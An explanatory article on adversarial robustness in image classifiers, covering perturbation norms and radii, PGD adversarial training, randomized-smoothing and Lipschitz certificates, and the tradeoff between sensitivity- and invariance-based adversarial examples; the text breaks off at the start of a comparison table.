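# Choosing a perturbation radius: the tradeoff between robustness and invariance in learned representations

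## What is a perturbation radius, and what does robustness within it promise?

A perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change to an input under which a machine-learning model must keep the same output. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In an early demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels of a photograph by about one step of the 256-step brightness scale. People cannot see the change, yet GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, put the altered photograph in a different class. The usual response to such attacks is to choose a distance measure and a radius, then require the model to give the same answer for every input within that radius of a known example.

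If the radius is too small, an attacker can use a perturbation slightly larger than the radius without changing what the picture shows. A radius that is too large includes pictures of different things, and the model has to treat them as the same.

### Inputs, distances and true labels

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses, scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network computes in layers, and a representation is the vector that an intermediate layer passes on to later layers or to other tasks. Robustness can mean that the label stays the same when x changes slightly, or that the representation barely changes.

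The true label is defined separately. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) assumes an oracle O, a function that gives every possible input its true label, or a "garbage class" if the input shows nothing anyone could label. In practice, agreement among human judges stands in for the oracle.

A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each pixel's value in a four-pixel picture rises or falls by 0.1, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If only one pixel changes, by 0.2, the ℓ2 norm is still 0.2 but the ℓ∞ norm doubles to 0.2.

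The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the small picture contains the version with four slight changes but not the version with one larger change, while an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 contains both. The gap between the norms grows with the size of the image. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ length of 0.3 and an ℓ2 length of 8.4. A radius therefore means little without a specified norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, counts both the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification, and adds that neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 is a perfect model of human perception.

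### Robust error and adversarial training

The ordinary error of a classifier is the share of inputs that it gets wrong. Its robust error at radius ε is the share of inputs with at least one wrong answer anywhere in the ball:

L_ε(f) = E [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

Here E is the average over inputs x with labels y, Δ is the change, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Since Δ = 0 is permitted, robust error is never lower than ordinary error. The label y belongs to the unaltered input.

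Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why even a tiny ε can raise the error. These models multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels and ε = 0.01, the total shifts by 100m, though each pixel changes by only 0.01. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

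Adversarial training tries to lower the robust error directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, and L for the loss, a graded measure of how wrong the output is. The inner problem is to find the worst change within the ball. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects the result back: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one. In symbols,

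x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images with their original labels. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies using the gradient at the worst point to improve the worst case. It assumes a smoothness that these networks lack, but the loss on altered images fell steadily in the experiments all the same.

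For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 within ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels within ε = 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% against a one-step attack, while the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. These 2017 accuracies under attack are upper bounds on true robustness, because a better attack might find errors that PGD missed. To check how likely that was, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, though the team acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

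### What a certificate proves

A certificate removes this doubt about undiscovered attacks by proving that the model's output is constant within a stated radius R of an input. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, call such a radius sound if no input within R receives a different label, and complete if any larger radius would contain one that does. Most certification methods for neural networks are designed only for soundness, so they return a lower bound on the distance at which the model's output first changes.

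Randomized smoothing is a method that works for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier f and build a new one, g, from it. To classify x, they add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f on many noisy copies, and let g return the label that f gives most often. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the top class for every input within the ℓ2 radius

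R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the point with 99% of the bell curve to its left, about 2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If the noisy copies split 80 to 20 instead, the radius falls to about 0.42. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel through its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

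In the proof, the radius comes from the worst-case base classifier. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker shifts x by δ, which shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p_A around x, the one whose top-class probability falls most under the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Even for that classifier, the top class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the radius in the formula when p_B = 1 − p_A. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone, because for any larger shift there is a base classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed answer changes.

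The guarantee covers g, not the original network f. Cohen and colleagues had to estimate p_A from 100,000 samples per image, so each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Rounding errors in software can also make a certificate wrong even when the mathematics is correct. Jin and colleagues exploited these errors to find adversarial examples just inside computed radii, with success rates of up to 15% against an MNIST network that another kind of verifier had certified. To prevent this, they propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding.

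A more basic limit is that the formula for R depends only on the noise level and the base classifier's own probabilities, not on the oracle, so a model can have a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. This measure checks the label only at the centre of the ball and assumes that the same label is right everywhere else in it.

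### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues distinguished two failures that this assumption conflates. In both, the model classifies an input x correctly, and x is then changed to an input x* within ε of it.

A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an x* for which the model's output changes, f(x*) ≠ f(x), although the true label stays the same. Adversarial training and certificates address this familiar kind. The commonly used formal definition requires only that the output change and that x* lie within a set distance of x, with the unstated assumption that every change within that distance preserves the true label.

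An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* whose true class differs from that of the original input x, O(x*) ≠ O(x), while the model's output stays the same. A model that fails in this way is excessively invariant, meaning it does not respond to changes that matter for the task.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the class-change distance, the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

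ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor the garbage class }

The four-pixel picture shows how this works. Let the task be to tell a falling stroke from a rising one, and let the true answer be whichever diagonal is brighter in total. The falling diagonal has 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the rising one 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Darkening the two bright pixels and brightening the two dark ones by the same amount closes the gap of 1.4 four times as fast as any single pixel moves, so the diagonals draw level at a change of 0.35 per pixel. The class-change distance is 0.35 in ℓ∞, or 0.7 in ℓ2. (It varies between inputs: for a fainter stroke, with 0.6 on one diagonal and 0.4 on the other, it is only 0.1 in ℓ∞.)

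Suppose a classifier looks only at the top-left pixel and answers "falling" when it is above 0.85. Darkening that pixel by 0.06 flips the answer although the stroke still falls, so the altered picture is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. Training for robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 would rightly penalise this classifier, because every picture in that ball still shows a falling stroke. At a radius of 0.4, the ball also contains the picture with 0.5 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.4 in the bottom row, where the rising diagonal is brighter. A model that is robust at 0.4 has to call this picture "falling", which makes it an invariance-based adversarial example. Robust error compares every output with the label of the original picture, so it counts "falling" as a success here and would count the correct answer, "rising", as an error.

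So a promise of robustness at radius ε is a promise of correct answers only where ε is smaller than ε*(x).

### How the customary radii became customary

Most work on image classifiers has used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 or 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) for CIFAR-10.

The original argument for an ℓ∞ radius came from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255 of its range, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier has no good reason to respond when every pixel changes by less than that. This supports a very small radius. For MNIST they used a much larger one, ε = 0.25, and defended it in a footnote, arguing that each pixel is essentially binary, meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people can read the altered images without difficulty.

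The footnote sets a natural upper limit of 0.5 on the radius. If every pixel changes by less than 0.5, ink stays brighter than blank paper. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that beyond 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey. Radii of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 are all below this limit, but the limit is based on single pixels in an idealised black-and-white image, and people recognise digits by strokes and contrast. The remark about human readers also concerned images altered to mislead a model, not to look like a different digit.

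Mądry and colleagues then set the radii that others adopted. Their paper lists 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10 among its experimental settings, next to step sizes and iteration counts, without deriving them there. They said they wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of similarity to future research. They also released both networks and publicly invited attacks on them, which gave later researchers a reason to use the same radii. The radius later increased on MNIST, where models became robust most easily. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues were examining two defences at a radius of 0.4, one with a certified accuracy of 87% and the other with a reported robust accuracy of 60%.

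For CIFAR-10, a leaderboard helped settle the choice of radius. RobustBench, which ranks robust image classifiers, most often reports results at 8/255, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). The paper calls this radius unrealistically strong because even simple algorithms detect the altered images almost perfectly. But an image that software easily flags as altered can still show the same object. The radius is also eight times the step that the precision argument covers, so it needs a different justification.

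Recent papers mostly justify their choice of radius by visibility and precedent. *QShield* (2026) uses different radii for different datasets on the grounds that MNIST is nearly binary and tolerates larger changes, while CIFAR-10 needs smaller ones to preserve visual fidelity. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, follows previous work in setting ε to 8/255 for every dataset except TissueMNIST. For that greyscale dataset it cuts ε to 3/255, because the usual radius might change true labels.

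## Why can no single radius suit every input?

A common radius has to stay below the class-change distance ε*(x) of every input it covers, but it should also be large enough to stop the attacks that matter. These demands conflict because some inputs lie much closer to another class than others do, and because, around any one input, a long step in one direction can preserve the meaning while a short step in another changes it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls dependence on the input locality and dependence on the direction anisotropy, and notes that norms have neither property. Giving each input its own radius helps only with locality.

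### Some inputs lie closer to another class than others

Suppose three inputs lie on a line: A at 0 with the true label plus, B at 1 with minus, and C at 10 with plus. A classifier that is robust at radius r gives the same label to every point within r of an input. At r = 0.4, the interval around A ends at 0.4 and the interval around B begins at 0.6, so a classifier can label both inputs correctly. At r = 0.5, both intervals include the midpoint, which cannot be labeled both plus and minus, so A and B need a radius below 0.5. C is 9 away from B, the nearest input with a different label, so its radius could be 4.5 even if the space between them were divided equally.

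Between r = 0.5 and r = 1, a classifier can still label all three inputs correctly, but it cannot be robust at both A and B. From r = 1, B lies inside A's interval, so a classifier that is correct and robust at A must mislabel B. At r = 4, a classifier that labels all three inputs correctly can be robust only at C, so its robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that outputs plus everywhere mislabels only B, so its robust error is 1/3. Minimising robust error would therefore select the less accurate classifier.

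Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, reduce the problem to two equally likely points that have opposite labels and are less than the perturbation radius r apart. A classifier that labels both points correctly has a robust error of 1, while one that gives every input the same label has a robust error of 1/2. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore disagrees with the one with the lowest robust error on half of all inputs. More data does not help, because a learning method that converges to one of these classifiers moves away from the other.

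A radius that is too large for only a few inputs does less harm. Chowdhury and Urner also prove that if a share δ of inputs lies within r of the boundary of the most accurate classifier (drawn midway between the classes wherever there is no data), then minimising robust error at r adds at most δ to the ordinary error. For example, a radius that is too large in this sense for 1% of inputs lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

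Inputs would lie at different distances from the class borders even if the classifier were perfect. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* that even a perfect classifier divides the input space into class regions, and that some inputs in each region lie arbitrarily close to its border. We cannot expect a large radius for those inputs, but inputs near the middle of a region can have one.

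### Why a safe common radius is not enough

A single radius could still be safe if real classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data, some classifier is both correct and robust at radius r on every input.

Yang and colleagues' classifier measures the distance from x to each class, divides it by r, and picks the class with the smallest value. For an input from the data, its own class has the value 0 and every other class has at least 2, because the classes are at least 2r apart. By the triangle inequality, a step of length r or less changes the distance to any class by at most r, so it changes each value by at most 1. After the step, the input's own class has at most 1 and the others have at least 1, so the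 prediction stays the same, apart from a possible tie when the step has length exactly r. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is not inherent. They found that four image datasets were separated in this sense at the radii then in use, apart from a few duplicate or noisy images.

The theorem shows that a classifier exists, but it may still be impossible to learn one from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. For each problem, a learning algorithm can find a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. These problems are constructed for the proof, so the result does not show that image classification has the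 same difficulty.

Even when learning succeeds, the closest pair of inputs with opposite labels determines the safe radius for every input. In the line example, r = 0.4 does not reduce accuracy, but a classifier that is robust at 0.4 may put its boundary at 9.5. A step of just over 0.5 would then change its prediction for C.

Chowdhury and Urner make the same argument with four points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have one label, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have the other. The left-hand pair is only 0.2 apart, so the common radius cannot exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 has optimal robust error at that radius, but it passes only 0.1 above (1, 0.9), even though the nearest point with the other label is 1.1 away. A boundary that rises towards the right would protect (1, 0.9) much better, but its robust error at radius 0.1 would be exactly the same.

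Their alternative gives each data point a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest point with the opposite label. Balls with opposite labels then never overlap, because if their centers are d apart, neither radius is more than d/2 and the two add up to at most d. For A, B and C, this rule gives radii of 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5.

### The most robust classifier that keeps its accuracy

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, let the shape of the protected region vary as well as its size. Each input x has a robustness region U_x, which can be almost any set of inputs around it. A classifier f is astute at x if it gives the true label y everywhere in U_x, and its astuteness is the share of inputs where this holds:

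A_U(f) = P[ f(x′) = y for all x′ in U_x ]

If every U_x is a ball of radius ε, astuteness is simply one minus the robust error.

The standard of accuracy is the Bayes optimal classifier, which gives each input its more probable label. It is defined only where data can occur, and an attacker can go anywhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore extend it: an input outside the data takes the label that the Bayes optimal classifier gives to the nearest point inside the data. They call the result the neighbourhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier. Its natural robustness regions are

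V_x = { x′ : x′ is closer to x than to any point whose more probable label differs from that of x }

Points with evenly split labels count as rivals too, and their own regions contain only themselves.

For the three inputs on the line, V_A is everything below 0.5, V_B runs from 0.5 to 5.5, and V_C is everything above 5.5. None of these regions is a ball centered on its input. V_B extends 0.5 to the left of B and 4.5 to the right because A is much closer to B than C is.

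By Theorem 4 in the paper, the astuteness of this classifier on the regions V_x equals the accuracy of the Bayes optimal classifier. This holds because any point in V_x is closer to x than to any data point whose more probable label differs from that of x. The point's nearest data point therefore has the same more probable label as x, and the classifier gives the point that label. The classifier is thus robust at every x it classifies correctly, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

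Theorem 5 states that no classifier can keep this accuracy on regions strictly larger than V_x at every x, but this is not quite true for regions of arbitrary shape. One counterexample adds a second minus input at 2, which moves the boundary next to C to 6, and takes each input's region to be all the points that the classifier labels the same way as that input. Every region is then strictly larger than V_x, and the classifier is still astute everywhere. The proof assumes that a region larger than V_x must overlap a rival's region, but it can instead include a distant stretch with the same label.

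The claim holds for balls. If the closest pair of rivals is d apart, their radii cannot add up to more than d, so at most one can exceed d/2.

Either way, the theorem rules out only a uniform improvement. In the original example, a classifier could move its boundary between B and C from 5.5 to 3. This would increase C's radius from 4.5 to 7 but bring the boundary closer to B. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true labels between 1 and 10, which three data points are not enough to determine.

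Nobody knows the full data distribution, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also asked which learning methods approach this classifier as the number of training examples, n, grows. One candidate is k-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the majority label of its k closest training examples. Its accuracy approaches the optimum only if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. For its astuteness to approach the optimum too, k must also grow faster than log n. This astuteness is measured on the regions V_x, shrunk slightly to keep them away from the boundary.

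The extra condition is needed because accuracy depends on the vote at one randomly drawn input, while astuteness depends on the vote at every point of a region. In their counterexample, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is labelled plus with probability x, so the right answer below 0.5 is minus. Near x = 0.4, a group of k neighbours has a plus majority with probability roughly e^(−0.02k). The number of separate groups in any fixed stretch of the line is proportional to n/k. If k is 10 log n, the probability for each group falls only as n^(−0.2), while the number of groups grows almost as fast as n. A wrong majority somewhere is then practically certain, and every input whose region includes that spot loses robustness. When k grows faster than log n, the probability falls faster than any power of n, and the wrong majorities disappear.

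The results of a small experiment agreed with the theory. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers, which weight training examples by closeness, on artificial data with circles of different sizes and 20% label noise. With an exponential kernel, astuteness approached 80%, the maximum possible with that noise, as the amount of data grew. A polynomial kernel that violates their conditions was accurate but did not become astute, and it did worse on larger regions.

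Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) had already trained networks on a related kind of region in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. They replaced the norm ball around each training point with the point's Voronoi cell, roughly the set of inputs closer to that point than to competing training points.

However, allowing regions of any shape can make robust learning harder. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) constructed regions for which some linear classifier is perfectly robust, but no method that outputs a linear classifier can reliably find a good one. With probability at least 1/7, the robust error of the classifier it outputs stays above 1/8. They describe these regions as combinatorial and unlikely to occur in practice, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that every choice of region allows reliable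 learning.

### Direction matters as well as distance

Suppose an input has two features, s and t, and the oracle assigns the true label from s alone, plus if s is above 0 and minus otherwise. Take x = (0.5, 0). The nearest input with another label is (0, 0), so ε*(x) is 0.5. The input (0.5, 3) is six times as far from x and still has the label plus.

The gap between the worst direction and a typical one widens as the number of features grows. Giraudon and colleagues consider a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance of r from an input, and add independent random noise between −ε and ε to every feature. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most exp(−r²/2ε²), which is 1% when ε is about r/3. In an image with 784 pixels, noise of that size typically has an ℓ2 length of about 5.3r, yet it rarely crosses a boundary that a direct step of length r would reach.

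The norm of a natural corruption is a poor measure of its effect on an image. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* illustrates this with Gaussian noise, motion blur and altered saturation applied to the same image, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. The three changes are equally large under this norm, regardless of what each does to the image's content.

Tramèr and colleagues base their argument for a tradeoff on this mismatch. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, from any input, every input of the same class is closer than every input of another class. The distance in the two-feature example is misaligned, because (0, 0), which is in a different class from x, is closer to x than (0.5, 3), which is in the same class.

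Misalignment is a very easy condition to meet. Wherever two classes touch, an input right next to the border is closer to a member of the other class than to most members of its own. The three inputs on the line are also misaligned, because B is closer to A than C is. The definition covers both uneven distances and uneven directions, but it does not measure how severe either is.

Tramèr and colleagues derive a dilemma from misalignment. Let x₂ be the closest input to x with a different true label, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input of the same class as x but farther from x than x₂ is. If a model is robust only up to ε*(x), it might misclassify x₁. If it is robust beyond ε*(x), it gives x₂ the same label as x, although their true labels differ.

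The part about large radii is a strict proof. As with the four-pixel picture, x₂ is then an invariance-based adversarial example for any model that is correct and robust at x, whatever its architecture or training. This also holds at a radius of exactly ε*(x), which Tramèr and colleagues classify as small, because a ball that includes its edge contains x₂. The proof requires the model to be robust at x, which training with a large radius does not guarantee.

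The claim about small radii is weaker and is hedged with "might." A classifier that reads only the sign of s is robust at x with a radius of 0.4 and labels (0.5, 3) correctly. A second classifier that follows the sign of s when t is at most 1, and answers minus otherwise, is equally robust at x at that radius but mislabels (0.5, 3). Both have the same robust error around x at radius 0.4, so training to minimize that error gives no reason to prefer the first. Whether (0.5, 3) counts as a sensitivity-based adversarial example depends on the attacker's budget, since a test that allows only perturbations of up to 0.4 would never reach it.

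A radius of ε*(x) or more guarantees a failure near x, while a smaller radius still allows failures outside the ball. No radius rules out both kinds of failure, though a model may still avoid both if something other than the radius leads it to use the right features.

### An aligned distance would already solve the task

Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues shows that finding a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as building a perfect classifier, and a perfect classifier would make the robustness requirement unnecessary.

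Given an aligned distance, one labelled example per class is enough to classify every input correctly, however complicated the classes are. Each new input q gets the label of the example closest to it. Under alignment, q is closer to the example from its own class than to any of the others, so the closest example has the correct label.

Conversely, we can use a perfect classifier to define the distance between two inputs as 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they do not. All members of a class are then closer to one another than to anything outside it, as alignment requires. Any radius between 0 and 1 suits every input, but computing the distance requires classifying both inputs first.

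The lemma allows for distances that are imperfect but still better than norms. Alignment is a strict standard, since a single misplaced pair of inputs violates it. Alignment also does not guarantee a common radius. Suppose two compact classes are 2 apart, while two members of a third, more spread-out class are 5 apart and lie 6 from everything else. Each input is closer to its own class than to any other, so the distance is aligned. But covering the third class requires a radius of 5, which would merge the other two.

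### What a radius for each input leaves unsolved

If every input had its own radius, slightly below ε*(x), inputs near a border would no longer limit the protection of inputs far from it. No ball would contain an input with a different true label, so the requirement would no longer force a model to be excessively invariant.

The problem of direction remains, because the shortest class-changing step limits a ball on every side. For x = (0.5, 0), the radius has to stay below 0.5, which still leaves (0.5, 3) unprotected. A region that doesn't have to be a ball can extend further in some directions than in others. If the only other data point is a minus at (−0.5, 0), then V_x is the whole half-plane where s is above 0, which includes (0.5, 3). But if the minus is at (−0.5, 3) instead, it is only 1 away from (0.5, 3), while x is 3 away, so the neighbourhood preserving classifier wrongly labels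 (0.5, 3) minus. This happens because the distance treats s and t as equally important, though more data near (0.5, 3) would correct the mistake.

Another difficulty is that ε*(x) depends on the oracle, while a training set shows only where other examples are. With the minus at (−0.5, 3), half the distance from x to its nearest rival is about 1.58, more than three times ε*(x). Balls of that radius around the two points do not overlap, so the data show no conflict. Yet the ball around x includes (−0.5, 0), whose true label is minus, and a model that is correct and robust at that radius must classify it as plus.

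## What happens when the radius is too small?

A radius below ε*(x) leaves out many changes that preserve an input's meaning, though it never forces a model to merge inputs with different meanings. For example, a digit 1 might be drawn as a white stroke on black, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right switches 20 pixels off and 20 others on. A person would still read a 1, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √40, about 6.3, so it lies far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 or an ℓ2 ball of radius 2. A small rotation has a similar effect. Tramèr and colleagues treated rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels, in images 28 pixels across, as changes that keep the label when they built altered digits.

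A certificate for radius R does not show whether the model classifies inputs outside that radius correctly. An attacker can therefore get around the guarantee with a label-preserving change whose norm is slightly larger than R, or with a type of change that preserves the label but has a large norm. Cullen and colleagues (2023) point out that published certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples.

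Probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model's answer stays correct under random changes, is a less strict measure with the same limit. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make it more cautious by searching for the most harmful noise distribution, but they consider only distributions confined to a ball of fixed radius.

### Accuracy beyond the trained radius

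Robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error, can never rise as the test radius grows, because each larger ball contains all the smaller ones. How soon it falls depends heavily on the radius used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained four MNIST networks with PGD, each at a different ℓ∞ radius, and attacked all of them at 0.3 and 0.4:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
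|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The network trained at 0.3 lost 85 points of robust accuracy when the attacker's radius grew from 0.3 to 0.4. Training at 0.4 moved the drop to a larger radius without reducing accuracy at 0.3. But robust accuracy doesn't account for perturbations that change a digit's true label, so the larger training radius may have a drawback that these results don't show.

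A network can be robust up to one radius and fail just beyond it. Suppose, for example, that its first layer subtracts 0.3 from each pixel and sets negative results to zero. On a black background, this removes every change of up to 0.3. If an attacker raises 500 background pixels by 0.4, the layer passes on 0.1 from each, and these small signals can add up to a large one in later layers. Training at a radius of 0.3 never produces such inputs, so it doesn't correct the network's response to them.

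*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found a similar decline on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained a network with two convolutional layers against 20-step PGD, weighting clean and altered images equally in the loss. The network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 72.98% at 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. The attacker's radius doubled, so the decline is less abrupt than the one on MNIST. Both experiments used small networks and simple images, and neither shows how steeply a large CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model loses accuracy beyond its training radius.

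On CIFAR-10, training at a larger radius to protect against larger perturbations lowers accuracy. The *SORA* paper trained networks at ℓ∞ radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy on clean images fell from 87.9% at the smallest radius to 79.9%, 72.2% and 67.7%. Accuracy under a 10-step attack, apparently at the training radius, fell from 66.9% to 48.6%, 37.3% and 27.1%. A larger training radius also doesn't guarantee any robustness. Networks trained at 16 levels with MultiGrad, another fast training method in the same comparison, scored 74.9% on clean images and 0% under attack.

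If measured accuracy rises with the radius, the attack is failing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that classify ballot images, one network's measured robust accuracy was 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the image with any other. When the attack used a different loss function, measured accuracy no longer rose with the radius for any model.

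### Robustness under another norm

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked MNIST models by changing at most 25 pixels, each by any amount. (The number of changed pixels is called the ℓ0 norm.) The network with 92% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 scored 0% against this attack. A network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 2 scored 40% against the 25-pixel attack but 1% at the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

The shapes of the balls account for much of this. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, so a model trained at 0.3 has never met such a change. The ℓ2-trained network has the opposite gap, since a change of 0.3 in every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, four times its training radius. For a change Δ to an image with n pixels,

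‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖Δ‖∞.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√n, and no larger one. On MNIST, where √n is 28, an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.07. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.3 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3, which is too small to include changing one pixel by a third of its range.

Some robustness does carry over. The Binary-ABS classifier kept 63% accuracy against the 25-pixel attack and 77% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the pixel changes. Training at an ℓ1 radius of 15 gave 65% accuracy against the 25-pixel attack, even though fully switching 25 pixels produces an ℓ1 norm of 25. These figures are only upper bounds, but they are evidence against the idea that robustness always ends at the edge of the training ball.

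To withstand rotations and shifts, a network has to be trained on them specifically. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly and then adds an ℓ∞ change. The larger the ℓ∞ radius, the harder it was to train a network that withstood both.

### Certificates smaller than the model's real robustness

A sound certificate can be too small because the model's answer really does change nearby, or because the method cannot prove more. Certificates based on Lipschitz constants show how the second problem arises. A network with two classes computes a score f(x) and answers according to its sign. If the score changes by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 change in the input, then the answer is constant within

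R = |f(x)| / K.

Finding the smallest valid K for a whole network is hard, so most methods multiply the bounds of the individual layers. With three layers whose bounds are 2 each, K is at most 8, and a score of 4 gives a certified radius of 0.5. If the smallest valid K were actually 2, the answer would stay the same up to a radius of at least 2.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduce this loss by building the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a bound of 1, and so does the product. They trained networks of one to two billion parameters this way. On ImageNet, an earlier network of this type, BRONet, had a certified accuracy of 37.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. LipNeXt's accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher at that radius. At a radius of 1, it was up to 8 points higher than that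 of earlier Lipschitz-based models.

Randomized smoothing has reached larger radii, as in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 83.8% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0, computed on a small Jetson device.

Percentages at radii in three different norms are hard to compare, so the last column of the table below shows how much each colour value would change, in brightness levels out of 255, if the whole radius were spread evenly over the image. The calculation assumes 32 × 32 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 224 × 224 for ImageNet, with three colour values per pixel.

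| Source | Images | Accuracy | Radius | Levels per value |
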